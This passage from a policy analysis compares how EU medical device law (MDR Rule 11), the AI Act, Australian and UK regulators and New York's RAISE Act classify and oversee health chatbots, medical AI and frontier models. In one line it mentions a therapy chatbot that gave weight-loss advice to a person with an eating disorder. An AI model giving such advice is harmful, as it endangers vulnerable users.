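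Australia draws a similar line. Harradine explains that a scribe becomes a device if it generates a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment recommendation that nobody mentioned in the consultation. The TGA has asked suppliers to explain what their scribes do, but answering is voluntary. Its review of health chatbots was still being planned in July 2026. The review aims to have suppliers either remove medical functions or register their chatbots before continuing to supply them. The TGA already lists chatbots that suggest treatment to consumers as an example of medical devices.

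Australia's experience with mental health apps shows the risk of exemptions. In 2021 it excluded some digital mental health tools from device regulation because it expected separate national standards to cover them. But those standards are voluntary, and they apply to services, not products. According to Harradine, the regulator, the TGA, has identified only a few tools that meet all the conditions for the exclusion, yet people in the sector still believe that all digital mental health tools are excluded. In a consultation, 62 per cent of respondents said the exclusion was no longer appropriate, and the TGA is now working on options to change or remove it.

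### Can authorities look past the disclaimer?

Defenders of the present system reply that companies can't escape regulation with a disclaimer. The MHRA does reject general disclaimers such as "not for diagnosis" if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, for example on its website or in a sales presentation. One of its examples is a scribe with an "insights" button that suggests diagnoses. The MHRA counts it as a device despite the warning next to the feature and the company's claim that the product only summarises conversations.

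The MHRA also tells makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from a product's design and presentation. This test is useful for chatbots because people who upload their blood results to a service called "Health" will probably expect health advice, despite any disclaimer.

American law may allow regulators to go further. The Petrie-Flom Center article argues that the FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and from what the company knows about how people use it. OpenAI knows that people ask about symptoms. If it builds in no safeguards to stop ChatGPT Health from giving diagnoses, the article contends, diagnosis is part of the intended use. But the article acknowledges that the FDA leaves such chatbots unregulated.

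The argument is attractive, but it would turn nearly every maker of a general-purpose chatbot into a maker of medical devices, because they all know that people ask chatbots about symptoms. A narrower version, limited to products that a company promotes for health and connects to medical records, would be easier to apply. It would be harder to use in the EU, where a product's intended purpose does not depend on how people actually use it.

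Authorities also have to use their powers. In TU Dresden (2024), Stephen Gilbert, a professor of device regulation, called for enforcement of existing law against clear cases of unsafe chatbot apps. Two years later, named examples of such enforcement are still scarce. Harradine lists the TGA's options, from warning letters to injunctions, fines and criminal prosecution, but names no product the agency has used them against. She reports that many software devices in Australia remain non-compliant despite extra time and education. The TGA told Information Age (*Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*) that it routinely monitors the market for new products that may be devices.

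Regulators may get more help from the companies that run app stores. The TGA is talking to them about whether health software should display its intended use and regulatory status, and about how to remove illegal products quickly. This approach looks promising because one store hosted all 1,055 chatbots that Chu and colleagues found.

Britain plans to give the MHRA stronger powers. A national commission on AI in healthcare recommended them in September 2026, as the government announced in *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that the powers would include financial penalties. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that ministers accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October. British and American regulators were still working on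 rules better suited to generative AI that month, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

The clearest European case is still Dermanostic, which a competitor, not an authority, took to court. It may not help much against undeclared chatbots, because neither side disputed that the app was a medical device. If the maker of a certified chatbot sued an undeclared rival, it would first have to prove that the rival's product was a medical device, and the rival would cite its own description of the product to argue that it wasn't.

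### Software that hospitals build themselves

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make a device and use it on its own patients without the usual conformity assessment, so a hospital can avoid a notified body even if it states openly what its software is for. According to Freyer and colleagues, the main conditions are that no equivalent device is on the market and that the hospital doesn't produce its device on an industrial scale, sell it or transfer it to another legal entity.

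The exemption makes sense for small-scale work. Suppose a university hospital trains a program on its own patient records to predict sepsis. The developers work in the same building as the doctors who use it, so they can hear about mistakes quickly. The program has also learned from the kind of patients it will assess. A notified body's fees could easily end such a project, especially since the hospital can't recover them through sales.

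The Commission's reform would loosen the conditions. A hospital could transfer its software to other health institutions if public health, patient safety or patient health justified it. If a company later brought an equivalent product to market, the hospital could keep using its own for ten years. A draft report in the European Parliament would reduce the demands further by applying the basic safety requirements proportionately. It would also drop the hospital's duty to publish a declaration about the device.

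Freyer and colleagues expect these changes to help hospitals develop and share useful tools, but they identify three weaknesses:

- The conditions would exclude very little software. Every medical device is supposed to serve patients' health, so that ground for a transfer is easy to meet. A hospital can also add or change a feature and say that no equivalent product exists.
- AI could remain in routine use for years without the outside review that a competing commercial product needs.
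- A company could supply software that a hospital then puts into service under its own name and quality system, so that it reaches patients without the company's own conformity assessment.

The transfer rule weakens the best argument for the exemption. If 20 other hospitals adopt the sepsis program, their doctors won't know the developers, and their patients may differ from those in the training data. The program would then be much like a commercial product, except that no notified body would have examined it. Without the public declaration, patients and researchers might not know it was in use. A sensible compromise would keep the exemption for the hospital that built the software but require some outside review once several others use it.

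### Does stricter regulation reward staying undeclared?

Every duty the law adds to declared devices gives companies more reason not to declare one. Suppose a medical claim would earn a small company an extra €100,000 over five years. If its chatbot is in Class I and the paperwork costs €60,000, the company gains by making the claim and registering the product. If the chatbot is in Class IIa, a notified body's fees alone average about €137,000 over the same period, so the company does better to drop the claim and sell a well-being app, perhaps with much the same code.

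Marsfeldt and colleagues treat this as a legitimate choice. They point out that staying outside the MDR saves time and money and leaves designers freer to change the product. They also note that some tools can improve people's health without being medical devices. But the company has to avoid medical claims and decisions about individual patients, and it gives up the trust that certification can bring among doctors and hospitals.

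So a company's incentive to declare its product depends on its customers. Companies that sell to hospitals or want insurers to pay have good reasons to declare, as Prof. Valmed's maker did, but those that sell directly to the public have fewer, because people can download a well-being app without asking about its class. Undeclared products are therefore likely to be most common where no professional would notice a mistake. Supposedly harmless advice can still do damage. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) mentions a therapy chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to someone with an eating disorder.

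No one knows how many companies have avoided device status in this way. Svempe's survey doesn't measure this, because it went to software makers in the EU's device database, which leaves out those that never declared a device. Marsfeldt and colleagues show how a company could avoid device status but don't measure how often it happens. Researchers might get a rough idea by searching old app-store descriptions for apps that dropped their medical claims around May 2021 but kept the same functions.

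A usable Class I would reduce the incentive to avoid device regulation. Companies with low-risk health chatbots could declare them as Class I at a modest cost, and authorities would then know who made them and receive reports of serious incidents. Under the present Rule 11, many of these companies must choose between review by a notified body and no device regulation. However, a CE mark on an unreviewed chatbot could give users false confidence.

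Even if Class I were cheap and simple, it would probably do little about general-purpose chatbots. The maker of a mole app has to mention moles to find customers, but people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms without OpenAI promising a diagnosis.

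## How the EU AI Act inherited the medical classes

A program's MDR class also affects how the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, treats it. The Act bans a few uses of AI and reserves its most demanding duties for systems it calls high-risk. For medical devices, lawmakers relied on whether the MDR already requires a notified body instead of writing a new test of how dangerous the AI is. Most software needs a notified body only if it is in Class IIa or higher.

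### Two conditions for high-risk status

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current text. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The AI is itself a product under one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or is a safety component of such a product. The MDR is on that list.
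2. The product's own law requires a third party to assess it. For a medical device, the third party is a notified body.

A mole app that uses a neural network meets both conditions for being high-risk if it is in Class IIa or above. The app is itself a medical device because its maker intends it to help detect cancer, and a notified body has to assess it because of its class. In Class I, it would meet only the first condition and would not be high-risk.

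Software that isn't AI can't be high-risk under the Act, but the Act defines AI broadly. Luckner and Lauer point out in *Regulatorische Einordnung KI-basierter Produkte für die medizinische Anwendung* (2025) that the definition covers many first-generation medical expert systems, which apply logical rules to stored knowledge.

The term "safety component" matters mainly for AI inside hardware. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes a lawyer whose examples are AI that regulates the dose in an infusion pump or controls a surgical robot. Luckner and Lauer, who work for Germany's health ministry and its device regulator, found the term unclear for medical devices because it comes from machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrows the term. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency is no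 longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The change doesn't affect most apps, because they are devices in their own right.

The law firm Hogan Lovells reproduces a table from official guidance that applies Article 6(1) to each type of device. These are the main rows:

| Device containing AI | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| Most Class I devices | No | No |
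| Class I devices that are sterile, measure something or are reusable surgical instruments | Yes | Yes |
| Class IIa, IIb and III devices | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a hospital makes for its own patients | No | No |

The two columns of answers are identical, so the AI Act adds no separate assessment of medical risk. It also applies the same high-risk requirements to all the higher classes, so an AI hay fever app in Class IIa must meet the same requirements as a melanoma detector in Class III.

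Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* that a device's MDR class determines whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, and that this status doesn't change its class. Luckner and Lauer expect Rule 11 to put most medical AI in at least Class IIa, making it high-risk. Rule 11 thus determines much of the AI Act's reach in medicine, although lawmakers wrote it for software in general, seven years before the Act.

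### What changes when a product moves to Class I

Several of the high-risk duties address problems that the MDR leaves largely to the reviewer's judgement:

- **Data:** the maker must examine its training and test data for bias and gaps, such as too few melanomas on dark skin.
- **Accuracy:** the instructions must state how accurate the system is, which would give buyers a figure that is often confidential now.
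- **Human oversight:** the maker must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and guard against automation bias.
- **Use:** hospitals must assign competent people to oversee the system and must monitor how it works.

Suppose a hay fever app that uses machine learning moves from Class IIa to Class I. Its maker no longer needs outside review by a notified body, so the app no longer meets the second condition of Article 6(1), and all its high-risk duties end. On the narrow reading of the proposed Rule 11, a company could cause this change by rewording the app's advice.

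Some duties would remain:

- The MDR would still require a technical file, a clinical evaluation and reports of serious incidents.
- The AI Act's bans would still apply, including the one on AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm.
- The maker of a chatbot would have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and mark AI-generated content.
- The company would have to support its staff's understanding of AI, though since July 2026 it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level.

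The July law also lets makers of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect bias. The law states that this creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. The maker of a Class I skin app could therefore check whether the app works on dark skin, but the AI Act wouldn't require this check.

Emergency triage is an exception. Annex III of the AI Act separately lists certain uses as high-risk, including triaging emergency patients. A program that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department would normally be high-risk under this list, whatever its MDR class. The list probably wouldn't cover an app that sorts moles by urgency, since its users aren't emergency patients.

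If an emergency triage program were to fall in Class I, its maker would have to meet the high-risk duties but could still certify the program without an outside assessor. The European Union has specified that a system covered by both the MDR and the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses follows the MDR's assessment procedure.

### One assessment for both laws

The maker of a high-risk medical device has to comply with both laws but doesn't need two separate assessments. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), published by the European Commission, explains how to combine them. It is joint guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, in which member states coordinate their work on the AI Act. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), makers can add the AI Act's requirements to their existing quality system and technical file if they fully cover both sets of duties.

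For the mole app, the combined procedure would work roughly like this:

1. The maker adds material on training data, bias, accuracy and human oversight to the app's technical file.
2. The notified body checks this material as part of its MDR assessment.
3. The maker signs one declaration of conformity for both laws.
4. After sale, the maker follows one monitoring plan and reports health-related incidents through the MDR system.

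This should prevent a lot of duplicate paperwork. But Freyer and colleagues point out that the guidance isn't binding and doesn't remove the overlap, because the maker still has to satisfy every requirement of both laws.

Under the July law, notified bodies designated for medical devices can assess AI requirements if authorities have checked their competence in AI, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this interim power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the high-risk duties start for medical devices. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying, which suggests that bodies could continue assessing while they wait for a decision.

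Lawmakers should settle this point in advance. Slow designation under the MDR caused the earlier shortage of reviewers. The new procedure should be faster because authorities can reuse documents from earlier designations, but six months would leave little room for delay.

### The dispute over double regulation

In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act by moving the MDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The same package would rewrite Rule 11. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A laws. For products covered by Section B laws, the Act leaves those duties almost entirely to the laws themselves.

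Devices in Section B would keep the high-risk label, but Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that they would no longer have meaningful high-risk obligations.

The Commission justified the move by saying that two overlapping laws could stifle innovation. The manufacturers' association MedTech Europe agrees. Its article *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI that helps pathologists detect cancer. The maker must already demonstrate clinical validity under the MDR and monitor the product after sale. MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer.

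The argument is convincing about separate procedures, but the combined assessment already largely avoids those. It is less convincing about the duties themselves. The MDR requires sufficient clinical evidence, but reviewers disagree about what is sufficient, and a maker could have good overall accuracy figures without having checked for bias in its training images, a check that the AI Act requires.

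The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) opposed the move for this reason, writing in March 2026 that it would disable safeguards on human oversight, bias, declining performance and transparency. It also argued that the AI Act already allows companies to combine paperwork and that legislation should stay stable.

CPME's position is somewhat inconsistent, because it also accepts the Commission's new Rule 11, which makes Class I the default. Any AI software in Class I would lose the same safeguards as well as review by a notified body. The inconsistency matters little if Class I stays nearly empty, as many readers of the draft expect.

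BEUC and the co-signatories of its joint letter add that some of the AI Act's duties have no counterpart in device law, including those of hospitals that use AI and those that protect fundamental rights. Stephen Gilbert, the professor of device regulation, told Medical Device Network that the change would probably cause a "disorderly transition". He was particularly concerned about leaving the human oversight requirements unresolved.

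The Commission's draft does little to prevent such a gap, because it states only that the Commission "may" set AI requirements for devices "where needed", taking the AI Act into account. The law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* welcomes the relief for manufacturers but calls the proposal a surprise after so much work to make the two laws fit together.

### The compromise of July 2026

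While the MDR proposal was under discussion, lawmakers were also amending the AI Act through a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. On 26 March 2026 the Parliament adopted its amendments, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). One of them moved the product laws in Section A to Section B, as the Portuguese institute IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Medical devices would then have left most of the AI Act through the Omnibus rather than through the MDR proposal.

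The Council prevailed in the negotiations, and the two sides agreed on 7 May to keep medical devices in Section A. The Parliament had voted only weeks earlier to move them out. Freyer and colleagues write that both institutions rejected the move, which is true only of the final law. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the deal exempted industrial AI after sustained pressure from Germany, but it did not exempt medical devices.

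The European Union gave the Commission the power to limit specific duties that apply to high-risk medical AI, rather than granting a general exemption. The Commission can limit a duty only if the MDR protects people at least as well as that duty does and the limit doesn't reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. It must specify the systems, duties and conditions in delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block.

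This is a better way to deal with duplication than moving the whole MDR, because it requires comparing the two laws duty by duty. The AI Act's rules on quality systems overlap heavily with the MDR's, so they look like good candidates for a limit. It would be harder to show that the MDR already covers examining training data for bias. The power also doesn't extend to the article on organisations that use AI, so hospitals would still have to oversee and monitor the AI they use.

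Moving a product law to Section B need not weaken the rules, as machinery shows. The July law moves machinery there but obliges the Commission to write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028, with a consistent level of protection. The Commission's proposal for medical devices contains no such obligation or deadline. If lawmakers later move the MDR to Section B, copying the machinery provision would answer much of the doctors' criticism.

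The new timetable gives companies more time:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts limiting duplicated duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses on the separate list, including emergency triage |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for AI Act designation |
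| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in medical devices |

An emergency triage program that is also a medical device appears under both starting dates. The law is unclear about which one applies, so the program's maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

A further concession exempts products already on sale when the high-risk duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A mole app launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market without meeting those duties. AI intended for public authorities, which may include software for some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design doesn't change.

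The concession is reasonable for an infusion pump that has worked safely for years, but for AI it could discourage improvements. Retraining the mole app's network on more photographs of dark skin, for example, might count as a significant change and make all the duties apply at once. The MDR's transition rules create the same incentive to leave old software unchanged.

### The next attempt to move medical devices

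The July law didn't end the dispute, because the Commission's MDR proposal still contained the move to Section B. BEUC and the other groups wrote to the Commission on 15 July to oppose the move, and noted that the draft opinion from the Parliament's internal market committee also rejected it.

It is unclear whether the health committee kept the move in its vote on 3 December. RAPS reported that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, and TÜV-Verband's warning that day about exemptions from the AI Act suggests that the move may have stayed in. Even if the full Parliament backs the move, it would have to persuade the Council, which insisted on Section A in the spring.

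The possible outcomes would affect an AI program that is now in Class IIa as follows:

| What happens to the program | Notified body? | High-risk duties? |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in Class IIa and the MDR stays in Section A | Yes | Yes, from August 2028, minus any that the Commission limits |
| It stays in Class IIa and the MDR moves to Section B | Yes | Only those that the Commission adds to device law |
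| It moves to Class I | No | No, unless its use is on the separate list |

The MDR reform will probably not become law before 2027 or 2028, so companies could spend 2027 preparing for duties that legislators remove shortly before they take effect. A company that waits could be unprepared for those duties if the reform fails or leaves devices in Section A.

### Is it sensible to borrow the medical classes?

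Borrowing the classes has practical advantages. A company has to argue about its product's risk only once, and a court or authority that settles the MDR class also settles high-risk status. The same notified body can examine the medical evidence and the AI together. A separate AI classification for medicine would have needed its own criteria, and the trouble over Rule 11 shows how hard such criteria are to write.

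Mistakes in a device's MDR class now have consequences under two laws. If Rule 11 puts a harmless hay fever app in Class IIa, the maker has to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties as well as pay for a notified body. If a company wrongly puts a diagnostic app in Class I, it avoids both the high-risk duties and the notified body's review.

The gaps in device law carry over to the AI Act in the same way. A sepsis program that a hospital builds for its own patients isn't high-risk, and the Commission's reform would let the hospital share it with others. A general-purpose chatbot that answers health questions isn't high-risk under Article 6(1) either, if it doesn't count as a medical device.

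A device can need a notified body for reasons unrelated to its AI. For a sterile Class I device, the notified body checks only the aspects related to sterility, but its involvement can still make AI in the device high-risk. The July law excludes products that need outside assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, but sterility is a health matter, so the exclusion doesn't apply. Luckner and Lauer question how risk-based the AI Act is when such low-class devices can be high-risk, though they doubt that many of these products will contain AI.

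The more basic problem is that the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation address different risks. The AI Act's preamble lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness and lack of transparency as the reasons for its high-risk duties. None of these affects a program's class under the Medical Device Regulation's Rule 11. A Class I app could be far more biased than a Class IIb app, yet only the Class IIb app would have to meet the AI Act's data requirements.

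Changing the medical classes can remove the safeguard that justified the change. Australia puts some diagnostic software for minor conditions in Class I if a professional makes the diagnosis. If the EU did the same, an AI program placed in Class I because a doctor oversees it would also become exempt from the AI Act's requirement to make that oversight possible.

Lawmakers could get around this by listing other medical uses separately, such as diagnostic apps for patients, as they did with emergency triage. Makers of these products would then have to check for bias and publish accuracy figures, even for products in Class I. This would cost a small company less than an assessment by a notified body and would give users some protection. But it would also require a second list of medical uses, and companies would soon dispute which products belonged on it.

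## Whether other AI tiers have the same weaknesses

Outside medicine, the AI Act mainly uses a list of uses to decide which AI is high-risk. Legislators in Brussels and New York also use measurable quantities, such as the computing power used to train a model. Companies that build the most powerful models sort them by capability, using levels the companies set themselves. Each method avoids some of Rule 11's problems, but under all of them the company is the first to judge its own product.

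### A list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the AI Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It lists particular uses within each area, such as selecting job applicants or triaging emergency patients. An AI system is normally high-risk if its provider, the company that puts it on the market, intends it for one of these uses.

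A provider can still conclude that its own system isn't high-risk. Under Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces, a system on the list is exempt if its provider intends it only to do one of these things:

- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents in fixed folders;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text;
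- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's grades, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The exemption never applies to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's health, work performance or other characteristics. A program that ranks emergency patients by how ill they seem would probably count as profiling, so its provider couldn't use the exemption.

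The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months after the legal deadline for the final version. In the draft's examples, a program that sorts university applications by level of study performs a narrow procedural task, but one that scores or ranks the applicants does not. Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim can count as preparation, but recommending a decision on the claim can't.

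The second example resembles the medical distinction between informing and driving a decision, so similar disputes seem likely. According to the European Commission, meeting one of the four conditions is enough for an exemption even if some risks remain, so providers don't have to show separately that the system is low-risk. As with Rule 11, the test uses features that are easier to check than the probability of harm.

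### Who checks an exemption?

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The Commission tried to abolish this registration in its reform of the AI Act but failed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The July 2026 law left the four conditions unchanged.

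However, the European Union shortened the database entry, so providers no longer have to summarise why their system qualifies or list the countries where they sell it. The public will be able to see which condition a company relied on, but not its reasons. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, order changes and fine a company that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

The draft guidelines close some of the loopholes in medical device law. Adding a human overseer doesn't by itself take a system off the high-risk list, whereas under COCIR's proposal for medical software it could lower the class by two steps. Companies also can't avoid the high-risk label by dividing a system into modules that each look harmless, because authorities would judge the combination. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* also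 warns companies not to rely on disclaimers or narrow descriptions. The guidelines won't be binding, though, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

AI systems that are high-risk under Annex III must meet the duties on data, accuracy and human oversight that also apply to medical AI, but they rarely need an outside review. Biometrics is currently the only area on the list for which the law provides for outside assessors, so the provider of a recruitment program checks its own work whether or not the program is high-risk. The provider gains less from the exemption than a medical software company gains from Class I, because it wouldn't have to pay a notified body anyway. But a job applicant whom the program wrongly rejects can't count on an independent reviewer having checked the program.

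The lack of outside reviewers didn't prevent delays. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time, so lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because the EU gained time without fixing demands that Raposo considers excessive. The 2023 medical extension also allowed more time but left Rule 11 unchanged.

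It is too early to count how many systems are high-risk and how many are not, because the classification rules don't apply until December 2027. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk, but lawmakers added the exemption later. The database should eventually show how many providers use the exemption, but not how many should have registered and didn't.

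### Computing power

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have no single use to put on a list. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates them by their capabilities. In practice, the first test is how much computing power was used to train them.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company providing the model must notify the Commission within two weeks. The company can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this tier. A company with a model in this tier must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

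Training compute, measured in operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.02 × 10^25 and is above the threshold.

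Companies can't change these figures by rewriting a sales page, which is an advantage over Rule 11. But the two models in the example would probably be about equally capable and dangerous. A company could also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model may have many of the same abilities despite using far less computing power in its own training. As training methods improve, other models below the threshold will become more capable too. The Commission can adjust the threshold through a delegated act, which should be quicker than rewriting Rule 11.

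### Revenue

New York's law on powerful AI models, the RAISE Act, uses both computing power and revenue as criteria. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above the EU's threshold but below New York's.

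Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. A company with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year counts as a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The clause on civil penalties, which can reach $3 million for a repeat violation, mentions only large developers.

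Revenue is easy to check and hard to hide, especially since the law also counts the revenue of companies under the same control. It shows reasonably well which companies can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. Two companies could train identical models, and the one with few customers would have much lighter duties even if investors had given it billions. The test also lags. A company whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as large until January 2028.

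An earlier version of the law would have covered some of these companies. That version defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, according to a comparison on the legal website JD Supra. It also included distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, which narrowed the group with the heavier duties. The final definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation.

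### Capability levels that developers set

Leading AI companies also sort models by what they can do. A company might, for example, put a model that can break into well-defended computer networks in a higher tier and require stronger safeguards before releasing it. Capabilities indicate danger more directly than computing power or revenue do. But the company usually defines the tier, designs and runs the test, and chooses the safeguards itself.

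New York will require large developers to explain how they define and assess such thresholds, but it won't set any itself. A company can be fined for breaking its own plan, but it can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So if a model turned out to be just over a threshold, the company could raise the threshold instead of adding safeguards.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves a lot to the companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities companies must allocate: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. This makes it clearer who is responsible, but it doesn't put an outsider in charge of the rating.

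An outside check matters most when a company rates a model just below a threshold, because the company then has a reason to be optimistic. A developer that tests a model half-heartedly will find fewer dangerous abilities and may need fewer safeguards. The same problem would arise if the mole app's class depended on an error rate measured by its maker. New York's law requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to accept an evaluator's rating.

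### The tiers side by side

| Tier | What sorts products | Who decides | Reviewer capacity | Main way to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Purpose, and the harm a wrong decision could do | The maker, with a notified body above Class I | 52 notified bodies, which now have spare staff but are still slow | Make weaker medical claims, or none |
| Annex III | Listed uses | The provider, though authorities can overrule it later | Outside assessors for biometrics only, and national authorities that were set up late | Claim one of the four exemptions |
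| EU compute threshold | Training operations | The company reports, and the Commission rules on exceptions | The Commission's AI Office, which lawmakers want it to staff adequately | Train just below the threshold, or distil a larger model |
| RAISE Act | Training operations and revenue | The developer applies the test, and the state can enforce it | A state office that large developers pay for, but which doesn't approve models | Keep revenue or training compute below the threshold |
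| Capability levels | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | The developer | Some outside testers, but New York doesn't require their approval | Test weakly, or move the threshold |

Annex III is most like Rule 11, because both depend on what a company says its product is for. Thresholds for computing power and revenue are much less vulnerable to clever wording, but they can put equally dangerous models in different tiers. Capability levels could be the most accurate of these methods if the tests were good and someone independent checked them.

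### How far the medical comparison goes

Rule 11 couldn't classify a mole app without a declared use. Experience with medical wording is therefore useful for Annex III, which also depends on use, but is little help in deciding where to set a compute threshold. It becomes relevant again when a company turns a general-purpose model into a product. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) distinguishes frontier developers from companies that only build applications on other companies' models. A health chatbot built this way could do harm even if its maker isn't a frontier developer.

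Medical devices also have a much longer record. The EU has used its four classes since the 1990s, and researchers can compare products, though good data on software are still scarce. New York's law concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Regulators can't wait for a series of such disasters to find out whether a threshold was too high, so they will have to learn from tests and smaller incidents. The Commission has begun to ask companies about safety incidents, and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

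Medical device makers also pay reviewers whose approval they need before selling anything above Class I. New York's law requires no such approval, so it can't create a queue like the one that followed the MDR. If legislators required outsiders to confirm capability ratings, they would first need enough qualified evaluators. Finding them might be easier than in medicine, because only a few companies train frontier models while Europe has tens of thousands of device manufacturers. But if developers could choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators would have the same incentive as notified bodies to keep their clients happy.
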